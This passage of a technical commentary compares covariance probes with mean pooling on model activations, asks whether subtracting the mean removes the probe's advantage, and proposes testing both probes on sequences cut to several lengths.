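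For example, the covariance probe could distinguish the earlier sequences A, with tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B, with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the control could not, because the two sequences have the same mean.

Goodfire reports that subtracting the mean did not improve the probe, but not whether it made the probe worse. Its existing experiments may already show this. If the centred probe kept most of the gain over mean pooling, then multiplying averages could not be the main explanation for the gain, because subtracting the mean removes μμ'.

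A good comparison should also vary sequence length. Genes range from hundreds to millions of nucleotides, the published MAPS probes use at most 256 positions, and the prompts in EF-8B's test set average about 2,900 tokens before any reasoning. These experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of length.

Sequence length could favor either probe, because longer sequences dilute rare overlaps between features but give more accurate estimates of common ones. Testing both probes on the same sequences cut to several lengths would help separate these effects, although a contextual model may also compute different vectors for the cut sequences.
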